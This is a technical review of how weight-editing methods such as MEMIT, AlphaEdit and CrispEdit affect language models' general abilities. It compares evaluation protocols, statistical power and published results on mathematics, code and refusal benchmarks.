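Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, proposed using perplexity as an early warning of collapse, since running benchmarks after every edit would take too long. They built sets of 50, 1,000 and 10,000 English sentences from sources such as books, Wikipedia and web pages. When they edited each of three models to 23 different levels of perplexity, task scores generally fell as perplexity rose. Even the set of 50 sentences was good enough to screen tens of thousands of single edits. They counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse;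 the unedited models had perplexities of 37 to 68.

Two edits to GPT-2 XL show why the standard measures aren't enough. Changing the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft raised perplexity from 68 to 6,275. The model's score on PIQA, a two-choice test about everyday physical tasks, fell from 70.8 percent to 54.6, close to guessing, yet the model passed its specificity check. Changing Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto left perplexity and PIQA unchanged, but the model failed its specificity check. Fluency was 612 after the harmful edit, not far below the 643 after the harmless one.

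A perplexity threshold of 1,000 detects only models that have collapsed. After 107 ordinary MEMIT edits, made one at a time, Llama-2-7B's perplexity had risen only from 37.3 to 99.8, but its score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, had fallen from 18.6 percent to 1.2. Its PIQA score had fallen less, from 78.5 to 70.7. Yang, Sun and colleagues intended perplexity to detect drastic changes, not to make fine comparisons. An editor who wants to preserve abilities has reason to stop and run the slower tests once perplexity doubles.

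An average over mixed text can also hide damage to a rare skill. Suppose code makes up 2 percent of the tokens and its average loss rises by 1. Perplexity on code rises by a factor of 2.7, but perplexity on the whole mixture rises by only 2 percent. Each kind of text therefore needs its own perplexity measurement.

KL divergence is more sensitive than perplexity because it compares the models' probabilities for every possible next token. But many of the shifts it detects are harmless, and neither measure shows how errors build up when the model writes its own text. If an edit changed the model's preferred token at a random 1 percent of positions, only about 13 percent of 200-token solutions would stay the same. Some of the changed solutions would still be correct, but we would have to generate them to find out how many.

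### Similar subjects

An edit is most likely to leak to subjects like the edited one, so specificity is still worth measuring. The usual CounterFact test is too easy, however. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, noticed that after an edit moving the Louvre to Rome, mentioning the Louvre could make a model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Their test, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of each neighbouring prompt. A prompt becomes, for example, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". These are their results for single edits to GPT-J:

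| Editor | Specificity on CounterFact (%) | Specificity on CounterFact+ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 83 | 63 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 79 | 54 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |

The unedited model also loses 20 points, probably because the added sentence mentions the wrong answer. On the same prompts, the MEMIT-edited model scores one point lower than the unedited model on CounterFact and 23 points lower on CounterFact+.

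CounterFact's specificity score also misses changes because it only asks which of two answers is more likely. A model could switch from "French" to "Italian" for Montesquieu and still pass, as long as "English" stayed below "French". In the experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues, specificity hardly moved as λ changed 10,000-fold. They also measured how often the edited and unedited models had the same most likely next token after a neighbouring prompt:

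| λ | Specificity (%) | Same most likely token (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 0.015 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 0.127 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 0.431 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 74.3 | 0.539 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 0.552 |

At the usual λ of 15,000, specificity fell by less than two points, but the model's most likely next token changed on almost a quarter of the prompts. Some of these changes must be harmless, such as starting an answer with "The" instead of a name. Liu, Xu and colleagues show that agreement with the unedited model tracks the strength of the constraint better than specificity does, though that doesn't mean it tracks harm. They acknowledge that λ is only a rough guide to how much an edit preserves, and that a single token can't represent a whole answer. It makes sense to report both specificity and agreement,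 and to read a sample of the answers that changed.

Testing an edited model on subjects similar to the edited ones cannot show a collapse in mathematics or code. The test prompts resemble the edits, so their keys lie near the edited keys, while arithmetic uses other directions. After 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Ikram and colleagues measured almost the same specificity for AlphaEdit (32.4 percent) and CrispEdit (32.3 percent). On GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the model edited with AlphaEdit scored 45.5 percent and the one edited with CrispEdit scored 76.0 percent.

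### Free generation

Many editing papers score answers with teacher forcing. To score "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the tester gives the model the question and checks the first token it predicts, then supplies the correct first token and checks the second, and so on. The model never has to continue from its own mistakes, and the test stops at the last token of the correct answer.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaced this with a protocol closer to ordinary use, which Ikram and colleagues call WILD. Unlike the usual evaluation, it includes an instruction to answer the question in the prompt, and it lets the model continue from its own words until it produces a full stop, a line break or its end-of-text marker. A second language model then judges whether the whole answer is right, instead of a program counting matching tokens.

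Yang, Sun and colleagues also built a new dataset of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets. They edited Llama-2-7b-chat on questions that it had answered wrongly, one at a time, restoring the model after each edit. Six editing methods averaged 38.5 percent success, compared with about 96 percent under the usual evaluation. To find the cause, they tested each part of the protocol on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 questions. The rows below add one change at a time:

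| Evaluation | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, question only | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100 |
| With an instruction in the prompt | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| Language model judges the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 |

The largest drop occurs when the model generates text until it stops on its own. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. A model without chat training may also ramble before any edit, so the unedited model needs the same test.

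These figures measure the edits themselves, but the same scoring also affects measures of unrelated behaviour. On ZsRE, Liu, Xu and colleagues found that unedited Llama-3 got 40.6 percent of tokens right under teacher forcing when its own answer agreed with the dataset's, and 37.6 percent when it disagreed. Specificity scored this way is therefore a poor measure of whether the model knows the answer.

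After 1,000 sequential edits, fine-tuning averaged 40.5 percent success under WILD, and the other methods averaged only about 3 percent. Performance on unrelated questions averaged 21.3 percent across all methods, but only about 4 percent without GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights and scored 100 percent.

Teacher forcing remains common. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses it to score edits. *KLOD* (2026) uses it for its main results but adds a free-generation check on 500 cases.

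Tests of general ability also need free generation. After 3,000 ZsRE edits by plain fine-tuning, Ikram and colleagues measured 99.1 percent success with teacher forcing and 46.8 percent with WILD. When they asked about the status of the Cebu flowerpecker, a bird, the model repeated "endangered species" until it reached the output limit. Its MMLU score was almost unchanged, at 69.3 percent against 69.5 before editing, but it lost almost a third of its GSM8K score. After 10,000 edits with Adam-NSCL, MMLU was still 68.2 percent, while GSM8K was 2.0 percent. Standard evaluation software scores MMLU by comparing the probabilities of four answer letters, so a model can score well without being able to write a sentence.

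A reasonable set of tests would include multi-step mathematics, writing working code, following instructions and conversation. Refusal tests need both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, as in XSTest. A model that refuses everything would pass a test made only of harmful requests, and a model that writes gibberish might pass it too.

Free generation also has limitations. The judge makes mistakes, so someone should check a sample of its verdicts by hand. WILD answers are short (Ikram and colleagues allowed at most 40 tokens), so they provide little evidence about long documents.

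### Matching scores and incoherent text

In Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction of AlphaEdit, probability scores and generated text disagree for Llama-3-8B after 2,000 CounterFact edits. The consistency score measures how closely the model's writing about a subject resembles reference text that fits the new fact.

| Measure | Original paper, edited | Reproduction, edited | Reproduction, unedited |
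|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (%) | 98.90 | 99.25 | 7.80 |
| Generalization (%) | 94.22 | 93.40 | 10.58 |
| Specificity (%) | 67.88 | 68.96 | 89.48 |
| Fluency | 622.49 | 569.48 | 568.69 |
| Consistency | 32.40 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

The probability scores match, but consistency is lower by a factor of nine and the text was incoherent. The last column shows that the unedited model scored just as badly with the same code, so the low consistency score alone is not evidence that editing damaged the model's ability to write.

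Suresh and Hariharan suspected the text generator. It starts every prompt in a batch at the length of the shortest one, which may misalign the stored attention data for longer prompts. When they switched to a standard generator and ran prompts one at a time, the unedited model's consistency moved closer to the published values, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether editing had damaged the models or the code had another fault.

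The second experiment suggests damage to the model, since the new generator seemed to work on the unedited model. But the AlphaEdit model that Ikram and colleagues tested still solved 45.5 percent of GSM8K problems after 3,000 edits, and each solution requires several coherent sentences. They used different edits and a different evaluation program, so some of the incoherence in the reproduction may come from its code. Loading both models' saved weights into an independent program would be a good way to check.

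### Repeating the tests as edits accumulate

A model can pass every test after 3,000 edits and fail after 6,000. Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on up to 3,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan also found it stable over that range. When Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 edits, testing every 1,000, Llama-3-8B's scores for reading comprehension and refusals fell sharply after about 5,000.

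Measuring perplexity takes little compute, so it can be done after every batch. The slower tests can run every 1,000 edits, or sooner if perplexity jumps. Each comparison should be with the original model rather than the previous checkpoint, since a loss of half a point per checkpoint is easy to overlook but adds up to five points over ten checkpoints.

An odd result at a single checkpoint is worth rechecking before trying to explain it. In the reproduction, AlphaEdit's efficacy on GPT-J was 99.8 percent after 2,000 edits, 48.3 percent after 5,000 and 97.8 percent after 10,000. All four models scored between 48 and 50 percent at 5,000. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up, but also that GPT-J's recovery may reflect an evaluation error. An error seems more likely, because otherwise thousands of lost edits would have had to come back on their own.

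### How many questions a test needs

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 75 percent accuracy, that is 3.1 points on 200 questions and 1.2 points on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K. Treating two models' scores as independent makes the standard error of their difference √2 times as large, or 4.3 and 1.7 points.

Ikram and colleagues report that CrispEdit keeps the loss in general abilities below 1 percent on average. They used only 200 questions per task, so each question is worth 0.5 points on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. The rise in GSM8K from 73.5 to 76.0 percent after ZsRE edits is a net gain of five questions. ARC-Challenge fell by three or four points, or six to eight questions, on all three editing datasets, but these runs probably shared the same questions, so they aren't independent evidence. Samples this small can't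 establish a loss below one point, but they are large enough to show that CrispEdit did better than AlphaEdit on GSM8K, where the gap was 61 questions out of 200.

Pairing makes better use of the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference between two models on each question, because questions that both get right or both get wrong then add no noise. Suppose an edit turns 3 percent of answers from right to wrong and 2 percent from wrong to right, a net loss of one point:

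| Questions | Error of one score (points) | Error of the difference, unpaired | Error of the difference, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,319 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this loss at the usual 5 percent significance level, a test would need about 29,000 questions without pairing and about 3,900 with it. Pairing reduces the number by less if the edit changes more answers in both directions or if the model samples its answers at random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends averaging over several samples per question when answers are sampled at random.

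*When LLMs get significantly worse* uses an exact version of McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. If editing had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely. With 40 losses and 26 gains on GSM8K, the chance of at least that many losses would be just over 5 percent. An unpaired test of the same results would give about 27 percent.

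Failing to find a significant loss doesn't show that abilities survived, because a small test can miss a real loss. The editor should choose a tolerable loss in advance and check that the upper end of the loss's confidence interval is below it. Suppose an edit changes whether 5 percent of answers are correct, with no net loss. The one-sided 95 percent upper limit on the loss from a paired test is then about 2.6 points with 200 questions and 1.01 points with GSM8K's 1,319, so GSM8K is slightly too small to show that the loss is below one point.

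Prompts that test the same edit should be grouped when calculating the standard error, because they tend to pass or fail together. CounterFact has ten neighbouring prompts per edit, so 2,000 edits give 20,000 prompts. Suresh and Hariharan treated each edit as one observation, which gave a standard error of 0.64 points for specificity on Llama-3-8B. Treating all 20,000 prompts as independent would have given about 0.33. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles both paired and grouped questions.

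Repeated testing also produces false alarms. Five benchmarks at ten checkpoints make 50 comparisons, and at the 5 percent level two or three would look significant even if editing had done nothing. Before discarding an edited model over one such result, the editor should repeat that test with new questions.

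## How much survives in published experiments

Most early papers on weight editing tested the edited fact, its paraphrases and some neighbouring facts. In 2024, two groups also checked whether edited models could still do arithmetic, summarise a conversation or answer exam questions, and found that the models often could not. Newer editing methods preserve these abilities much better, but published results for the same method still range from almost no damage to complete collapse.

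### Early evidence of harm

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1-7B and LLaMA-2-7B with facts from ZsRE and tested them on eight tasks, including mathematics, dialogue, summarisation and sentiment analysis. As they made ROME edits one after another, scores fluctuated and drifted downward. When they used MEMIT to make all the edits in one batch, larger batches usually did more harm.

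Their most striking result was that LLaMA-1-7B's scores dropped to nearly zero on every task after one edit. Kwon and colleagues cite this without naming the editor, which makes it look like a result about editing in general. The editor was KN, which finds individual neurons linked to a fact and adds scaled word vectors to their weights. KN has no covariance constraint, so the result is not evidence against ROME or MEMIT.

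Gu and colleagues attributed the damage to the size of the weight changes. On GPT-2 XL, a single ROME edit changed a fifth of the entries in the edited matrix by more than 7.7 percent of their original value. After 15 edits, nearly three quarters had changed by that much. But size predicts damage imperfectly, and some of ROME's decline may come from an inconsistency later found in its original code. Gu and colleagues' remedy, RECT, kept only the changes to the 40 percent of entries with the largest relative change. This preserved over 94 percent of the editing performance and helped with summarisation and question answering, but sentiment analysis remained a problem.

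Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested longer sequences of single edits in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*. On Llama-2-7B, most editors left general abilities intact for fewer than 20 edits. Those abilities then declined quickly with ROME, while PMET, a relative of MEMIT, still caused little loss after several hundred edits. After 10,000 single edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Li and colleagues called this the muting effect and concluded that existing editors were suitable for a few dozen updates at most.

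### Exam questions, mathematics and instructions

Ikram and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, making 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of a dozen methods. The second column below is the share of edited questions that the model answered correctly in its own words under the WILD protocol.

| Editor | Edits answered (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
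| Unedited model | 2.1 | 69.5 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 47.7 |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6 | 69.2 | 39.5 | 29.6 |
| LoRA | 9.1 | 67.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| UltraEdit | 20.0 | 69.3 | 73.0 | 72.5 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 70.1 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 67.9 |

After editing with MEMIT, the model scored no better on MMLU than guessing among four answers, and it had lost the edits too. AlphaEdit stored most of the edits but lowered the model's score by 17 points on MMLU and 28 on GSM8K. CrispEdit stored the most edits, with no clear loss on these three benchmarks.

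Two other methods kept the model's abilities. UltraEdit, which computes its updates from a sensitivity analysis and running statistics, stored only a fifth of the ZsRE edits and 18 percent of the CounterFact edits. On WikiBigEdit, a third dataset, it stored 59 percent, against CrispEdit's 77. Ordinary fine-tuning of one carefully chosen layer stored 70, 61 and 50 percent of the edits on the three datasets. This method uses no reference text, so mathematics can be preserved through 3,000 edits without a covariance or curvature constraint. The constraint does seem to help when there are more edits. After 10,000 ZsRE edits, the model edited by one-layer fine-tuning answered 53.5 percent of the edited questions and the one edited by CrispEdit 77.4 percent, with GSM8K scores of 73.0 and 71.0. AlphaEdit had by then fallen to 0.3 percent of the edits, 22.8 percent on MMLU and zero on GSM8K.

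CrispEdit, the winner, was tested by its own developers, who tuned it more closely than its rivals. They chose its energy threshold separately for each dataset, and the value used for ZsRE had the highest edit success in their sweep. The other editors ran on the settings supplied with EasyEdit, a public software package. Tuning could account for much of CrispEdit's lead over one-layer fine-tuning on ZsRE, since its edit success was 71.2 percent at a threshold of 0.9. Tuning can't account for the gap with AlphaEdit in mathematics, because the model scored at least 73 percent on GSM8K at every threshold tested on ZsRE.

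CrispEdit's advantage in storing edits also depends on the prompt. The figures above come from prompts that begin with an instruction to answer the question. Without that instruction, AlphaEdit answered 73.9 percent of the WikiBigEdit questions and CrispEdit 28.4 percent. AlphaEdit also led on CounterFact, by 50.5 percent to 38.4. On these results, someone who cared more about edits working in any context than about mathematics might prefer AlphaEdit.

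CrispEdit also failed to preserve everything on a smaller model. After 3,000 ZsRE edits to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GSM8K was unchanged at 58.5 percent, but IFEval fell from 48.3 to 32.8 percent and ARC-Challenge from 52 to 42 percent. The IFEval loss is too large to be noise, even with 200 questions. One-layer fine-tuning lowered IFEval less, to 42.0 percent, and stored almost as many edits. AlphaEdit again reduced the model's scores to chance level.

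Damage also depended on the content of the edits. AlphaEdit's GSM8K score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 58.0 percent after WikiBigEdit, 45.5 after ZsRE and 37.5 after CounterFact, and plain fine-tuning had the same ordering (59.0, 50.0 and 18.0). With the correct preceding words supplied, the unedited model already predicted 34 percent of the answer tokens in WikiBigEdit, 26 percent in ZsRE and under 1 percent in CounterFact. Inserting answers that were less likely to begin with did more damage. The number of CounterFact edits a model can tolerate may therefore underestimate how many outdated facts can be replaced with true ones.

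### AlphaEdit over 10,000 edits

In their 10,000-edit runs, Suresh and Hariharan edited four models with CounterFact facts and ran nine benchmarks every 1,000 edits. All scores were F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

Llama-3-8B's scores held up over the first 3,000 edits. Beyond roughly 5,000 to 7,000 edits they declined on most tasks, and by 10,000 its MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. That is worse than guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers or was answering "no" almost every time. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B's BoolQ score collapsed within the first few thousand edits.

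GPT-J and GPT-2 XL looked steadier, and Suresh and Hariharan suggest that GPT-J's weights may suit AlphaEdit's geometry particularly well. But both models are older and started with low scores on several tasks, so those scores had little room to fall. On HellaSwag, their scores stayed low throughout, while Llama-3-8B started well above them and fell to their level.

GPT-J's efficacy rose from 48 percent at 5,000 edits to 98 percent at 10,000, and this rebound is unexplained. Its fluency also rebounded, falling from 522 to 312 and then rising to 533, so the fault can't lie only in the comparison of answer probabilities.

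An independent run makes a real collapse and recovery less likely. Liu and colleagues applied AlphaEdit to GPT-J with CounterFact facts, in the harder setting of one edit at a time, and counted only the model's top answer. Efficacy declined gradually, from 95.9 percent after 5,000 edits to 82.6 percent after 10,000, with no dip in the middle. A bad checkpoint or a faulty evaluation at 5,000 edits would fit both experiments, but it would also cast doubt on the other three models' efficacy at that point, which was almost the same as GPT-J's. The evidence that Llama-3-8B deteriorates after about 5,000 edits therefore depends on the benchmark curves, which Suresh and Hariharan measured at many more points.

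### Refusal of harmful requests

There is little evidence on how edits affect safety. Li and colleagues concluded that even a few dozen edits can compromise it, based on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which they used to test how well the model classifies statements as toxic or harmless. Neither test measures whether the model refuses requests. Many of the edited models also scored better after 100 edits than before, which Li and colleagues attribute to severe damage.

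TruthfulQA in particular seems unable to detect a broken model. In experiments by Ikram and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 50.7 percent on it before editing and 51.3 percent after MEMIT had reduced the model's mathematics and instruction-following scores to zero. A stable TruthfulQA score after editing is therefore almost no evidence that the model still works, and a small drop is hard to interpret.

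XSTest is a better test because it mixes harmful and harmless requests. Suresh and Hariharan found that Llama-3-8B began with the highest score of their four models and kept it until about 5,000 AlphaEdit edits, then dropped sharply to the level of the other three. They suggest that refusal may be less sensitive to editing than factual knowledge is, since all four models ended at a similar score. But that may be the score a model gets when it doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which never had safety training, stayed near that score for most of the run.

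A single F1 score also can't show whether Llama-3-8B had started complying with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones, which are failures that need different remedies. With one editor and only one model that started out well, the experiment establishes that long editing runs can damage refusal, but it provides little evidence about how many edits are safe and none about whether refusal degrades before or after mathematics.

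### Code models

In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) edited models to use changed versions of Python functions, such as a `max` that returns both the largest value and its position. They then ran the models' programs on 924 problems involving functions that had not changed. The table gives the percentage of these problems for which at least one of five generated programs passed all the tests. For the last column, the researchers applied updates cumulatively, drawing on a set of 469 editing examples.

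| Editor | Model | After one edit (%) | After successive edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | CodeLlama-7B | 92 | 92 |
| | CodeQwen1.5-7B | 93 | 95 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 83 | 81 |
| Fine-tuning with a norm limit | CodeLlama-7B | 88 | 40 |
| | CodeQwen1.5-7B | 92 | 35 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 80 | 33 |
| MEMIT | CodeLlama-7B | 37 | 0 |
| | CodeQwen1.5-7B | 81 | 0 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 28 | 0 |
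| ROME | CodeLlama-7B | 45 | 0 |
| | CodeQwen1.5-7B | 75 | 0 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 36 | 0 |

The unedited models score 100 percent on this scale, presumably because Chhetri and colleagues kept only problems that each model could already solve. This baseline exaggerates the losses, because generated programs vary from run to run and a model may fail a problem it once solved even if its weights haven't changed. GRACE leaves the original weights alone and still scores between 81 and 95 percent, which gives an idea of the size of this effect. After MEMIT's first edit, CodeQwen scored about 12 points lower than with GRACE, and the other two models each scored 55 points lower.

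Losses of that size after one edit are far worse than any Meng and colleagues saw when they changed one fact about an athlete. The function edits may be harder to contain. A name like `max` appears throughout ordinary code, so its key is probably less distinctive than the key for a person's name, and the target is a whole program instead of a word or two. If the covariance came from Wikipedia, as it usually does, the constraint would also have given code little protection.

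After successive edits, some of the models could no longer write code. CodeQwen edited with PMET produced long strings of "defdefdef", which Python accepts as a valid variable name, so all of its answers counted as compiling but none passed a test. DeepSeek-Coder edited with PMET produced no usable output.

### Larger models

The 2026 experiments by Ikram and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Kwon and colleagues, and Suresh and Hariharan used models of up to about 8 billion parameters. For general abilities in larger models, the best evidence is still the 2024 work by Li and colleagues, who edited six Pythia models ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models lost their abilities more slowly under ROME, but size made no apparent difference under MEMIT. Li and colleagues summarise this as larger models suffering fewer side effects, which fits only the ROME results.

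Larger models might tolerate edits better, partly because their keys are longer and leave more directions free for edits. But they also have more layers above the edit in which an error could grow, so a safe number of edits for an 8-billion-parameter model may not carry over to one ten times larger.

### Why results for MEMIT disagree

MEMIT has both some of the best results and some of the worst. These runs all used CounterFact:

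| Source | Model | Edits | Application | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-J | 10,000 | one batch | specificity 83.5 → 73.7% |
| Kwon and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 2,000 | one batch | GSM8K at 4.0% |
| Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli | GPT-J | about 1,400 | one at a time | collapse |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 400 | one at a time | collapse |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 5,000 | one at a time, with history | efficacy 87.1% |
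| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | one at a time, with history | efficacy 0% |

Batch size explains much of the spread, including the gap between the two GPT-J runs. Ikram and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison using plain fine-tuning on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With 3,000 ZsRE edits, the GSM8K score was 50.0 percent after training on all the edits together and 6.5 percent after training on them in sequence. With CounterFact edits, sequential training cut the MMLU score from 67.4 to 33.4 percent. Their MEMIT baseline probably ran in sequence too, since they partly blame sequential editing for the baselines' failure to scale. If it had no history term, its collapse is what we would expect from the other runs.

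The history term accounts for most of the difference between 400 edits and 5,000 on Llama-3-8B. Those figures come from separate papers, but both experiments used the same model and dataset and edited one fact at a time. A sequential version of CrispEdit works similarly. After every 100 edits, it measures the two curvature matrices on the new edits and averages them into the stored ones. After sequential editing on ZsRE, the model answered 71.1 percent of the edited questions correctly and still scored 74.0 percent on GSM8K, so applying edits in sequence need not ruin a model if the constraint is updated to include them.

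How much behaviour appears to survive depends as much on what researchers measure as on how they edit. MEMIT's reputation for handling 10,000 edits in one batch rests on tests of neighbouring facts and fluency, and Meng and colleagues did not test mathematics. Kwon and colleagues did, and found that a batch of 2,000 edits left Llama-3.1 almost unable to solve GSM8K problems. A mathematics test might not have shown such a loss in GPT-J, which could do little mathematics before editing. The reference text also affected the loss, which was much smaller with Moir's text.

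Different scoring methods make some results look further apart than they are. The same badly damaged model can have an efficacy of 49 percent when the test compares two answers and 0 percent when it checks the model's top answer.

The choice of benchmark probably also explains a disagreement about which abilities degrade first. Li and colleagues found that editing harms all abilities about equally, whereas Kwon and colleagues found that mathematics and code degrade long before general knowledge. When a model collapses completely, as it did under MEMIT in the tests by Ikram and colleagues, it loses all its abilities at once, but milder damage is uneven. Under Adam-NSCL, the model kept its MMLU score but lost nearly half its score on GSM8K, where one wrong step in a long solution can make the answer wrong.

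Some results still conflict. With the history term and 10,000 single edits, MEMIT on Llama-3-8B failed on CounterFact but not on ZsRE. On GPT-J the pattern was reversed, and MEMIT scored 27.2 percent on CounterFact and zero on ZsRE. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference, and batch size and scoring cannot explain it because both were the same throughout.

Studies also disagree about how well AlphaEdit preserves unrelated behaviour after 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan saw little change in Llama-3-8B's MMLU score, while Ikram and colleagues measured losses of 11 to 22 points, depending on the dataset. Suresh and Hariharan gave the model no worked examples and Ikram and colleagues gave it five, which changes the task. They also used different editing software. Running both evaluations on one set of saved weights would show whether the discrepancy comes from the evaluation or the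 software, and would take a few hours at most.
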